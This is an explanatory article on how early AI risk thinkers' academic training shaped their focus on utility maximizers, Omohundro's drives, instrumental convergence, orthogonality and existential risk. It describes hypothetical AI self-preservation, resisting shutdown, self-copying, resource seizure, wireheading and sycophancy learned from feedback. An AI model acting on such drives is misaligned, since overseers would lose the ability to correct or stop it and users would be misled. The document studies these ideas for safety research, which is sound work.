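# How the academic backgrounds of early AI risk thinkers shaped which failures they studied

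## Who were the early AI risk thinkers, and what had they studied?

Researchers who work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) study how AI systems could cause human extinction or harm on a similar scale, and how people could prevent it. Individual authors wrote about the possibility throughout the twentieth century, and a small group made it a subject of sustained research between about 2000 and 2014. Most of that group had trained in physics, mathematics, philosophy or economics, and few had worked with neural networks, the programs that learn from data and now run every major chatbot. Machine learning researchers joined in larger numbers from the mid-2010s and brought other methods.

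The backgrounds of the early group may have affected which failure modes, or particular ways an AI system could go wrong, it studied. In a paper that *Timeline of AI safety* dates to 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine far more intelligent than any human whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole Earth over to making them. (Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the journal version under 2006.) No such machine existed, and Bostrom arrived at the example by reasoning about what a very capable system with that goal would do. In the 2020s, people who trained and tested chatbots found a quite different failure by examining the answers of existing models. The models tended to flatter their users and agree with users' mistaken opinions.

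### People and training

*From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) divides the history of the field into three periods. The first, up to 2000, was speculative. In the second, from 2000 to about 2014, the main authors reasoned with decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, especially under uncertainty. In the third, experimental work grew. The people in the table were active in the first two periods or founded institutions near the end of the second.

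| Person | Training | Career | Part in the early debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | Mathematics (PhD, Cambridge) | Codebreaker, statistician | Described the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines |
| Vernor Vinge | Mathematics (PhD, UC San Diego) | Professor, novelist | Popularized the idea of a technological singularity |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught | Researcher and writer | Co-founded MIRI |
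| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy (PhD, London School of Economics), with physics, logic and computational neuroscience | Philosopher | Founded FHI; wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) |
| Robin Hanson | Physics and philosophy (master's degrees), social science (PhD, Caltech) | Research programmer, then economist | Wrote on economic growth with machine intelligence |
| Steve Omohundro | Physics (PhD, Berkeley) | Computer scientist | Argued that most AI systems would seek resources and self-preservation |
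| Marcus Hutter | Physics (PhD, Munich) | AI theorist | Gave a mathematical definition of an ideal agent |
| Shane Legg | Computing and mathematics, then AI theory (PhD, Lugano) | AI researcher | Wrote a thesis on machine superintelligence; co-founded DeepMind |
| Max Tegmark | Physics (PhD, Berkeley) | Cosmologist | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute |
| Anthony Aguirre | Astronomy (PhD, Harvard) | Cosmologist | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute |
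| Martin Rees | Mathematics, then astrophysics (PhD, Cambridge) | Astrophysicist | Co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |

Physics was the most common subject among the eleven, seven of whom studied physics or astrophysics at some point. Only Bostrom took a doctorate in philosophy, so "philosophers" is a poor name for the group, even though much of its best-known writing used philosophical methods.

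Several of these people, most clearly Omohundro, also knew more about AI than the simple story suggests. According to his own site, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, he took his doctorate in physics and then became a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois. His publication list, *Scientific Contributions*, includes a 1987 paper on fast algorithms that behave like neural networks, and several papers from the 1990s in the proceedings of the main neural network conference. With Christoph Bregler, he built a system that learned to read lips from images of mouths. When he turned to the behaviour of future self-improving machines in 2007, he took his methods from microeconomics, a choice that a lack of experience with learning systems cannot explain.

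Good does not fit well either. He studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, broke German naval codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, and became a statistician. Yet in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and tried to explain its likely behaviour with a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a history of early ideas posted on the forum LessWrong, traces his first sketch of the intelligence explosion to a 1959 paper. That paper's title mentions perceptrons, which are early, very simple neural networks.

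Vinge, best known as a science fiction novelist, taught at a university for almost thirty years. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives his address as a department of mathematical sciences, and San Diego State University lists him as an emeritus professor of computer science. Hanson came to economics late, after nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA (*Robin D. Hanson*, his George Mason University page). According to *Robin Hanson*, a biography from his publisher BenBella Books, he worked in those years on AI, Bayesian statistics (using evidence to revise probabilities) and hypertext publishing, and did some of this work independently.

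Bostrom's first degree, at Gothenburg, covered AI as well as philosophy, mathematics and logic. He wrote a master's thesis in computational neuroscience in London in 1996, and in 2000 he published a short paper on how the brain's cortex could store complex memories. Hutter and Legg worked on AI full time, though mainly on its mathematical theory in this period. Legg later helped found DeepMind, the London company that trained some of the best-known neural networks.

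Yudkowsky presents a different difficulty because he had no academic discipline. He never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Any discipline that influenced him did so through reading he chose himself, and he may have chosen it to answer questions he already had.

Rees belongs on the list more for helping build institutions than for any theory of AI. Burden recounts that Rees, in his book *Our Final Century*, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture.

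The table also leaves people out. Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about the moral and technical consequences of automation in 1960. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence and that people had little choice but to build them. Histories of the field centre on Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly because these three did not found organisations to study the problem.

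### Institutions

The Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991, before there were any institutes, brought together people interested in using technology to transform human life. According to lukeprog, its members worked out many ideas there that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Because the early thinkers shared a community and, in some cases, a type of training, the two influences are hard to separate.

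Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the **Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)** on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to its tax filings, as recorded in *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant benevolent towards humanity. The institute began with a plan to build advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers of AI that others might build. Burden dates the name change to 2012, but the chronology puts it in the period that starts in 2013.

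Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Its staff studied AI alongside other large questions about humanity's future. Hanson was a research associate there. FHI also sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, a blog written mostly by Hanson and Yudkowsky between 2006 and 2009. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, which became the main online forum for this research.

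Rees set up the **Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)** in Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2013 as its launch year. CSER studies several threats to human survival, including engineered pandemics and AI.

Tegmark, Aguirre, Tallinn and two others founded the **Future of Life Institute (FLI)** in the United States in 2014. It works mainly through grants, conferences and open letters. Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel were the field's two main funders up to 2012.

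None of the four was a machine learning laboratory, and none had a team training large models in its first years.

### Basic concepts

An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person or a chess program. A *goal* is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about.

Because goals can conflict and actions can have uncertain results, decision theorists describe preferences more precisely with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *utility maximizer* is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

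Suppose a delivery robot can take a short road or a long one. Its utility function gives 10 to arriving early, 6 to arriving late and 0 to breaking down. On the short road it has an 80% chance of arriving early and a 20% chance of breaking down. On the long road it will certainly arrive late.

- Short road: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Long road: 1 × 6 = 6

The robot takes the short road. If its designer instead assigns a breakdown the value −20, the short road's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and the robot takes the long one. Suppose the short road also crosses a playground. The calculation leaves out the danger to children unless the designer has assigned it a value, so a robot with the original utility function will drive across the playground.

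Chatbots are built differently, by training a neural network. A *neural network* is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". *Training* sets the parameters. A training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. The result is a *learned model*, whose behaviour comes from parameters adjusted on data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

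Some tasks have no correct answer to compare with. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and then receives a *reward*, a number that scores what it did, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Chatbot developers often base the reward on people's judgements of the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people tend to give flattering answers higher marks, training will make flattery more common, although nobody asked for it.

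Reward and utility are easy to confuse because both are numbers that someone wants to be high. In the robot example, the utility function is part of the agent's definition. It specifies what the robot prefers, and the robot's choices follow from it by arithmetic. A reward is a signal that changes a model during training. It does not guarantee that the finished model prefers high reward, or that it has stable preferences at all. Burden accepts that most modern AI systems are maximizers "in some sense", since reinforcement learning agents learn to maximize expected reward and most other systems learn to minimize expected error. This describes the pressure on a model during training, but does not settle what the model will do in situations its training did not cover.

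### How a discipline can steer research

A discipline can shape research through the questions its members find interesting, the tools they learn, and what they accept as a finding.

Several of Bostrom's early publications concern the doomsday argument, which tries to use a person's place in the order of all human births to estimate how soon humanity will end. Others deal with the cosmological constant, human extinction, and what is lost by delaying the settlement of the universe. Someone who works on such subjects will readily ask what intelligent machines mean for humanity's entire future, and may see little of interest in a program that gives bad advice. Hanson, the economist, wrote about how fast the economy would grow once machines could think.

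In a 2004 book, the legal scholar Richard Posner worried about machines that become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species. Bostrom and Yudkowsky instead imagined machines that keep their goals and pursue them too well. According to a 2013 MIRI blog post quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*, this is a major difference, though much of Posner's analysis is consistent with theirs. His example shows that someone working apart from the main group could picture the danger differently, but one author is too few to show that lawyers and philosophers fear different kinds of machines.

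Tools matter because researchers can only make progress on problems that fit the available methods. For his 2007 paper, Omohundro adapted a theorem from microeconomics about expected utility so that it assumed only that an agent avoids being exploited. He used it to argue that AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources even if nobody designs them to. The method doesn't require a working machine, which was a great advantage in 2007. However, its use is weak evidence of training outside AI because, as Burden points out, AI research at large was also moving towards models of rational agents that maximize expected value.

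Disciplines also differ in what counts as publishable work. A philosopher can publish a thought experiment if it exposes a mistake in how people reason, a mathematician needs a proof, and machine learning researchers usually expect a measurement on a working system. Omohundro met the machine learning standard in the 1990s with lip-reading research that measured how accurately a system recognized speech, and his 2007 paper relied on its argument. Bostrom could support his paperclip machine only by argument, because in 2003 there was no system on which anyone could have tested it.

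## Why did they picture advanced AI as a utility maximizer?

Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about machines that nobody had built, so they had to assume something about how those machines would choose between actions. Since the 1940s, economists and decision theorists had been developing a theory of choice to describe people and firms. In that theory, an agent with consistent preferences behaves as a utility maximizer. The theory does not depend on how the agent is built, so Omohundro and Bostrom could apply it to future software. AI researchers had already adopted much the same model.

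### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about choices between *lotteries*, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four conditions, or axioms, that they placed on an agent's preferences:

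- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two options. It either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it keeps that ranking when someone mixes both options with the same chance of a third outcome.

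Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does. Their method also measures utility. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and degree size on a thermometer.

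The theorem does not imply that the traveller calculates anything. It also gives no reason to obey the axioms, and people often break them. In a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so these choices violate Independence and no utility function fits them. Yet many people who choose this way see nothing irrational in it.

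In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to situations where nobody knows the probabilities. He used an agent's preferences between actions to derive both a utility function and probabilities that represent the agent's beliefs. An AI acting in the real world would usually face this kind of uncertainty.

### The money pump

Decision theorists often defend Transitivity by showing that an agent that violates it can lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 each time to swap an option for one it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, which leaves it with A again and $3 less.

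1. It pays $1 to swap A for C.
2. It pays $1 to swap C for B.
3. It pays $1 to swap B for A.

The agent now holds A again and is $3 poorer, although every swap matched its preferences. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent has no money left. An agent that preferred A to C would have refused the first offer.

A similar argument, the *Dutch book*, concerns beliefs. If an agent's probabilities break the rules of probability theory, a bookmaker can offer it several bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss.

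### Omohundro's drives

When Omohundro took up this reasoning in 2007, he ran Self-Aware Systems, a company working on software that could improve itself. His *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) began with disasters caused by programming errors, including the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket and radiation overdoses given to 28 cancer patients. He concluded that programs should write software instead of people. Such a program would have to divide memory and running time among its parts without knowing what problems it would meet. Omohundro first used the economic model of expected utility as an engineering tool, to work out how a program could do this.

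Omohundro also used it as a forecast. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he pointed out that an AI with a complicated history might not obey any particular list of axioms. He therefore replaced the axioms with what he called vulnerabilities, which are anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. For example, an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley would drive round in circles. The resources he listed were space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), which reflects his training in physics.

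His argument has four steps:

1. A system that can change itself will look for changes that help it reach its goals.
2. Vulnerabilities waste resources that the system could spend on its goals, so it has a reason to remove them.
3. A system with no vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximizes expected utility.
4. Self-improving systems will therefore come to resemble utility maximizers, whatever their original design.

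Omohundro illustrated the second step with a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors never encountered shiny bumpers. A self-improving machine, he argued, would look for its own weaknesses before anything exposed them. He therefore expected classical economics to describe AI systems better than it describes people.

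The fourth step matters most for the role of academic background. Omohundro told AI researchers at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 that he did not care whether a system used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the same pressures would act on all of them (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). He knew the details of learning systems from his own research, but he left them out because his argument implied that they would not matter in the end.

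In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) derived four "drives" from rational behaviour: to use resources efficiently, to survive, to acquire more resources, and to find new ways of raising utility. He defined drives as tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example was a chess robot. It can't win games if someone switches it off, so it tries to prevent this and copies itself onto other machines. It may also try to build a spaceship, since most matter and energy lie beyond the Earth.

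### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom separated the prediction about drives from the story about machines repairing their own preferences. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), he made the more general claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. He named this *instrumental convergence*, and listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as the means. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and nobody would use it for filing a tax return, which most people do to save themselves trouble.

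He also allowed exceptions in which an agent might change its own goals to make its promises believable to trading partners, or delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. Omohundro had mentioned similar cases in 2008 and credited one of them to Carl Shulman, another early writer on AI risk.

Instrumental convergence is about means, so one could accept it and still hope that a very intelligent machine would choose good ends. Bostrom argued against this hope with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine can use that skill to find the best way to cure a disease or to count grains of sand.

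The idea has a long history in philosophy. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reasoning alone cannot move anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account to pay a debt, but the arithmetic would not influence a merchant who did not care about the debt. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," Hume wrote. He added that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger makes no mistake of reasoning.

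Bostrom acknowledged the connection to Hume but did not want his thesis to depend on it. He argued that even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, an agent could have desires strong enough to override them, or could be highly intelligent without forming those beliefs. He also discussed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational, but for Bostrom he could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is what would make an AI powerful. Bostrom's training in philosophy shows here, since he was adapting an old dispute about whether reason can set goals.

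The paperclip machine illustrates both theses. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) presented it as the possible result of a mistake by well-meaning programmers. Its pointless goal is an example of orthogonality, and it shows instrumental convergence when it resists any change to that goal and spreads its factories from the Earth into space.

In the same paper, Bostrom explained why such a goal would last. Someone with a goal will not usually choose to lose it, because that would make the goal harder to reach. He limited this argument to machines with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. Humans may have no top goal. In 2003, then, a machine with one fixed goal was partly a design that Bostrom recommended, since a superintelligent machine built that way would stay friendly if it started out friendly.

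### The same model in AI research

Mainstream AI researchers used the same picture. The standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first appeared in 1995 and organizes the subject around the *rational agent*, which picks the action it expects to score best on some measure of performance, given what it has observed and already knows. When outcomes are uncertain and goals conflict, the measure is expected utility. Computer science students therefore learned the model without having to read economics.

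The textbook also includes a thought experiment similar to the paperclip machine. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a program told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build computers for the task. Minsky had built a neural network machine in 1951, so this kind of thought experiment did not come only from people who lacked experience with the technology.

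Hutter took the model to its mathematical limit. In work that he began publishing in 2000, he asked how an agent should act if it knows nothing in advance about the world it is in. One can write the idea behind his answer, AIXI, as a single formula:

AIXI = the π that maximizes Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is a policy, a complete rule for what to do after any series of observations and rewards.
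- μ (mu) is a possible world, and Σ means that one adds up the results for every world that a computer program could simulate.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the world μ.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that world. A world with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so simple worlds count for more.
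- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect in that world.

This has the same structure as the delivery robot's choice of road, with possible worlds in place of possible outcomes. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K(μ) for every world. Hutter offered it as a definition of the best possible agent, so that researchers could compare real agents with it.

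Russell and Norvig treated the rational agent as a standard for engineers to aim at. The early AI risk thinkers used this model differently. Omohundro used it to predict what advanced systems would become even if their designers aimed at something else, and he based that prediction on the economic argument about exploitation.

*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) argues that the shared model also made the debate about safety too narrow. The paper accepts that treating intelligence as the maximization of reward served AI research well, because it gave researchers something to measure. But people who think only about pure maximizers can easily overlook other designs. A law-abiding company has compliance officers who block illegal plans, however profitable. Engineers could likewise build an AI that rules out illegal actions before ranking the rest by profit.

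### Failures that the model makes visible

Four failure modes follow from the model with little extra reasoning.

The first is a misspecified goal. A maximizer pursues its utility function as written, even if the designer left something out. Bostrom called one version *perverse instantiation*, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way its designers never intended and would hate. In one of Burden's examples, a machine told to end world hunger might kill people when they become hungry. Modest goals do not clearly help. A machine told to make one million paperclips and then stop can never be completely certain of its count, so it keeps counting to make success slightly more probable, and may turn the planet into counting equipment. Bostrom made the same argument about a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips, provided that it doesn't have to give up anything it values to do the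 extra checks.

A utility maximizer would resist shutdown because it can do little for its goal once it is off. Writing a utility function without this flaw later became one of MIRI's first technical problems.

Even a machine with limited goals can have reason to seek vast resources. Bostrom considered one that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use material from other planets to build computers that plan better and defences that protect the region it cares about. Once it had built a single probe able to copy itself, further expansion would take very little effort.

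The last is tampering with one's own reward. Omohundro's chess robot keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its utility function is that number, it can raise its utility most easily by changing the number and no longer playing chess. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats ignored food and pressed a button that stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains. Omohundro thought designers could avoid the problem by defining utility in terms of games actually won.

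Researchers at MIRI considered wireheading when they decided what kind of AI to study. In a note to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain that they do not have "today's reinforcement learning agents" in mind. Such an agent might wirehead, and it might never become superintelligent because it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. They instead discussed a future machine whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. They deliberately set aside systems trained by reward, although developers later used reward to train chatbots.

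### The dispute over coherence arguments

Writers on AI risk call an agent *coherent* if its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and call reasoning like Omohundro's a *coherence argument*. Critics accept von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof but dispute what it implies about machines.

Rohin Shah, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2018 that calling an AI a utility maximizer implies very little, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that does nothing except twitch perfectly maximizes expected utility if the function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the robot twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. Yet this robot will never steal resources or resist shutdown. The claim that advanced AI will maximize some utility function therefore predicts nothing unless it also specifies what kind of function.

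Defenders reply that the missing assumption is reasonable. People build AI systems to bring about results in the world, often without knowing the steps that would achieve them. If a system has preferences about future results and needs resources to reach them, wasting those resources by going in a circle is a mistake. This answers the twitching robot objection, but it makes the conclusion depend on a forecast about what companies will build, which does not follow from the theorem. People often care about their conduct as well as results, for example when they refuse to tell a lie that would help them, and developers might give machines similar preferences.

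In *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the link between the axioms and exploitation. He defines a coherence theorem as one proving that an agent risks choosing a *dominated* strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley argues that nobody has proved such a theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention losses. Money-pump arguments do, but they rest on further assumptions about how the agent trades.

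Thornley's main target is Completeness, an axiom philosophers had long doubted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is questionable whether anyone should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Suppose an agent prefers a boat to the same boat with a scratch, but has no preference between either boat and a piano. A trader might get it to swap the unscratched boat for the piano and then the piano for the scratched boat, leaving it worse off by its own standards. The agent can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the unscratched boat, it would refuse the scratched one. Its preferences remain incomplete, so no single utility function represents them.

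Thornley posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one critic replied that by this standard there are no impossibility theorems about voting either. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of fairness conditions, but people can reject its assumptions too. Thornley answered that he had taken his definition from earlier authors. The exchange is mostly about what counts as a "coherence theorem".

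Defenders can better reply that after the first swap, the agent acts exactly like one that is indifferent between the boat and the piano and prefers both to the scratched boat. A utility function describes that sequence of trades well. But in a different sequence, the same agent might keep the scratched boat when someone offers the piano, which fits a different utility function. The model therefore fails to predict the agent's trades, though it can describe them afterwards.

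Other critics distinguish between being open to exploitation and actually being exploited. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Adam Bales reconstructs the coherence argument from two premises: an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility to avoid exploitation, and advanced AI will probably avoid exploitation. He concludes that the argument fails, but thinks that examining why helps in deciding how to model advanced AI. In 2012, Bostrom, one of the two main originators of the utility-maximizer picture, had already rejected Dutch books as a general reason for agents to become coherent. He argued that an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

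Omohundro answered that other agents profit by finding and exploiting irrational behaviour, so a self-improving machine would remove its weaknesses before anyone found them. He added that it would do so only if the repair did not take too many resources. That is a large concession, because an agent in a complicated world has an enormous number of preferences to check against each other.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that coherence arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence in a system that already pursues goals to a minimal degree, but do not show that advanced AI must be coherent or have goals.

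In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), Katja Grace accepts that AI systems face pressure to become more coherent and asks how strong it is. No physical system, from a thermostat to a person, can carry out the calculations of a perfect maximizer. A system made of a huge number of fixed reactions could tidy a house reliably without ever having a reason to make itself more coherent. A system that does try to fix its preferences can also fail. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and lowers their value to match pears, but its preferences still run in a circle. Finding out how fast real systems would become coherent takes experiments, and the early arguments contained no estimate.

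*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether coherence is worth aiming for, and argues that maximizing expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It is unnecessary because a tool-like system can have consistent preferences within each task without a single utility function covering everything. It is insufficient because expected utility theory does not distinguish acceptable preferences from terrible ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers instead design each system to meet standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant.

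Bostrom could agree with the second half of this criticism, since the orthogonality thesis also implies that a perfectly consistent agent can have a terrible goal. Defenders dispute the first half. They say their argument is about systems that can pursue difficult aims across the whole world, as people do, and that AI companies are trying to build such systems. If so, the safety of a narrow tool would reveal little about them. The main disagreement is over whether developers can get the most valuable work from systems without broad, lasting goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review both positions in *Artificial Intelligence*. Eric Drexler, a former FHI researcher, argued in 2019 that very capable AI does not need such goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2022 that systems with goals handle complex tasks better, so developers will want them, and that training may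 produce them by accident.

Bostrom's two theses do not depend on money pumps, but critics have challenged them on other grounds. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued in 2015 that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which human intentions and training methods will restrict. A claim about almost all possible goals may therefore be true but irrelevant. Bales and colleagues consider this a good reason to study the goals that AI systems are likely to develop. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues reply that many generally intelligent people in history threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals.

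Omohundro expected machines to correct their own incoherent choices, but a recent proposal treats this as a job for developers. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes how to give a language model artificial choice problems and calculate a penalty from its answers. The penalty is zero whenever some utility function and set of beliefs could explain the answers, and developers could use it to test or train the model.

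## Why did they expect a sudden and permanent catastrophe?

A utility maximizer with a bad goal need not cause a disaster, because people can switch it off and try again if it is weak or if they notice the mistake in time. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky looked for permanent catastrophes because Bostrom, drawing on philosophy and cosmology, gave priority to disasters from which humanity could never recover. They expected a sudden one because both thought that a machine able to improve itself might become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone could correct it.

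### The study of extinction

Bostrom's early speciality was *observation selection effects*, the distortions that arise because evidence can only reach someone who exists to observe it. For example, even if life died out early on nearly every planet, anyone who asked how easily life is destroyed would live on a planet where it had survived. Life's survival on Earth for billions of years therefore doesn't show that life is hard to destroy. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom warned that, for the same reason, people cannot infer from humanity's past survival that humanity is safe.

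The best-known argument of this kind is the *doomsday argument*, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter devised in the 1980s and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far, and humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 200 trillion. Someone initially gives the early end a probability of 1%. If they are equally likely to occupy any place in the order of births, the chance of occupying their actual place is 1 in 200 billion if humanity ends early and 1 in 200 trillion if it ends late. Their place is therefore 1,000 times more likely if humanity ends early, which raises the odds of an early end from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%.

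Bostrom thought that this reasoning might be sound in theory but that applying it to humanity's actual situation would be a mistake. He reached his own estimate in other ways, and considered it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. Even if the doomsday argument is correct, it doesn't identify what will kill everyone. To do that, one has to list possible causes and judge each of them.

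Bostrom defined an *existential risk* as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and he ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct by rough probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (machinery built with atomic precision) first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might be living third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He knew that some readers would find the simulation risk frivolous next to nuclear war. But he included it because he applied a philosopher's standard of evidence. He had an argument for taking the simulation hypothesis seriously, and he thought it dishonest to omit the danger until someone refuted that argument.

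The same paper includes slow catastrophes, which Bostrom called "whimpers". In one, competition gradually favours beings who no longer care about anything that people value today. In another, which Hanson had described in the 1990s, settlers race across space and use everything they find to send out more settlers. These processes could take a very long time, but people might be unable to stop them once they started.

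### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later rather than sooner. His most cautious figure covers only biological humans in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way:

- 10^13 stars × 10^10 people per star = 10^23 people alive at one time.
- If each person lives for a century, that makes 10^23 lives per century.
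- A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay costs more than 10^13 lives, or ten trillion.

If people could live as computer simulations, the number would be far larger. Bostrom assumed that machinery around one star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that simulating a human brain needs about 10^17. On those figures, each second of delay means about 10^29 fewer lives. He also mentioned an estimate of 10^46 lives per century from a paper by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, but set it aside because no known technology could use energy so efficiently.

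Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximize the total number of good lives should put reducing existential risk before everything else, even the faster technological progress that these numbers seem to support. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now will probably change the date of space settlement by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

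Similar arithmetic can rank the failures of AI systems. Suppose faulty systems kill a million people a year for a century before engineers repair them, a total of 10^8 deaths. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that an AI destroys humanity and so prevents just one century of life in the settled supercluster. The expected loss from this second failure is 10^17 lives, a billion times larger. Someone who accepts these figures will study the improbable total failure even if the repairable one is certain to happen. Repairable failures then matter mainly if they change the chance of a total one. They could change it a great deal if both kinds of failure have the same causes, but the calculation doesn't show whether they do.

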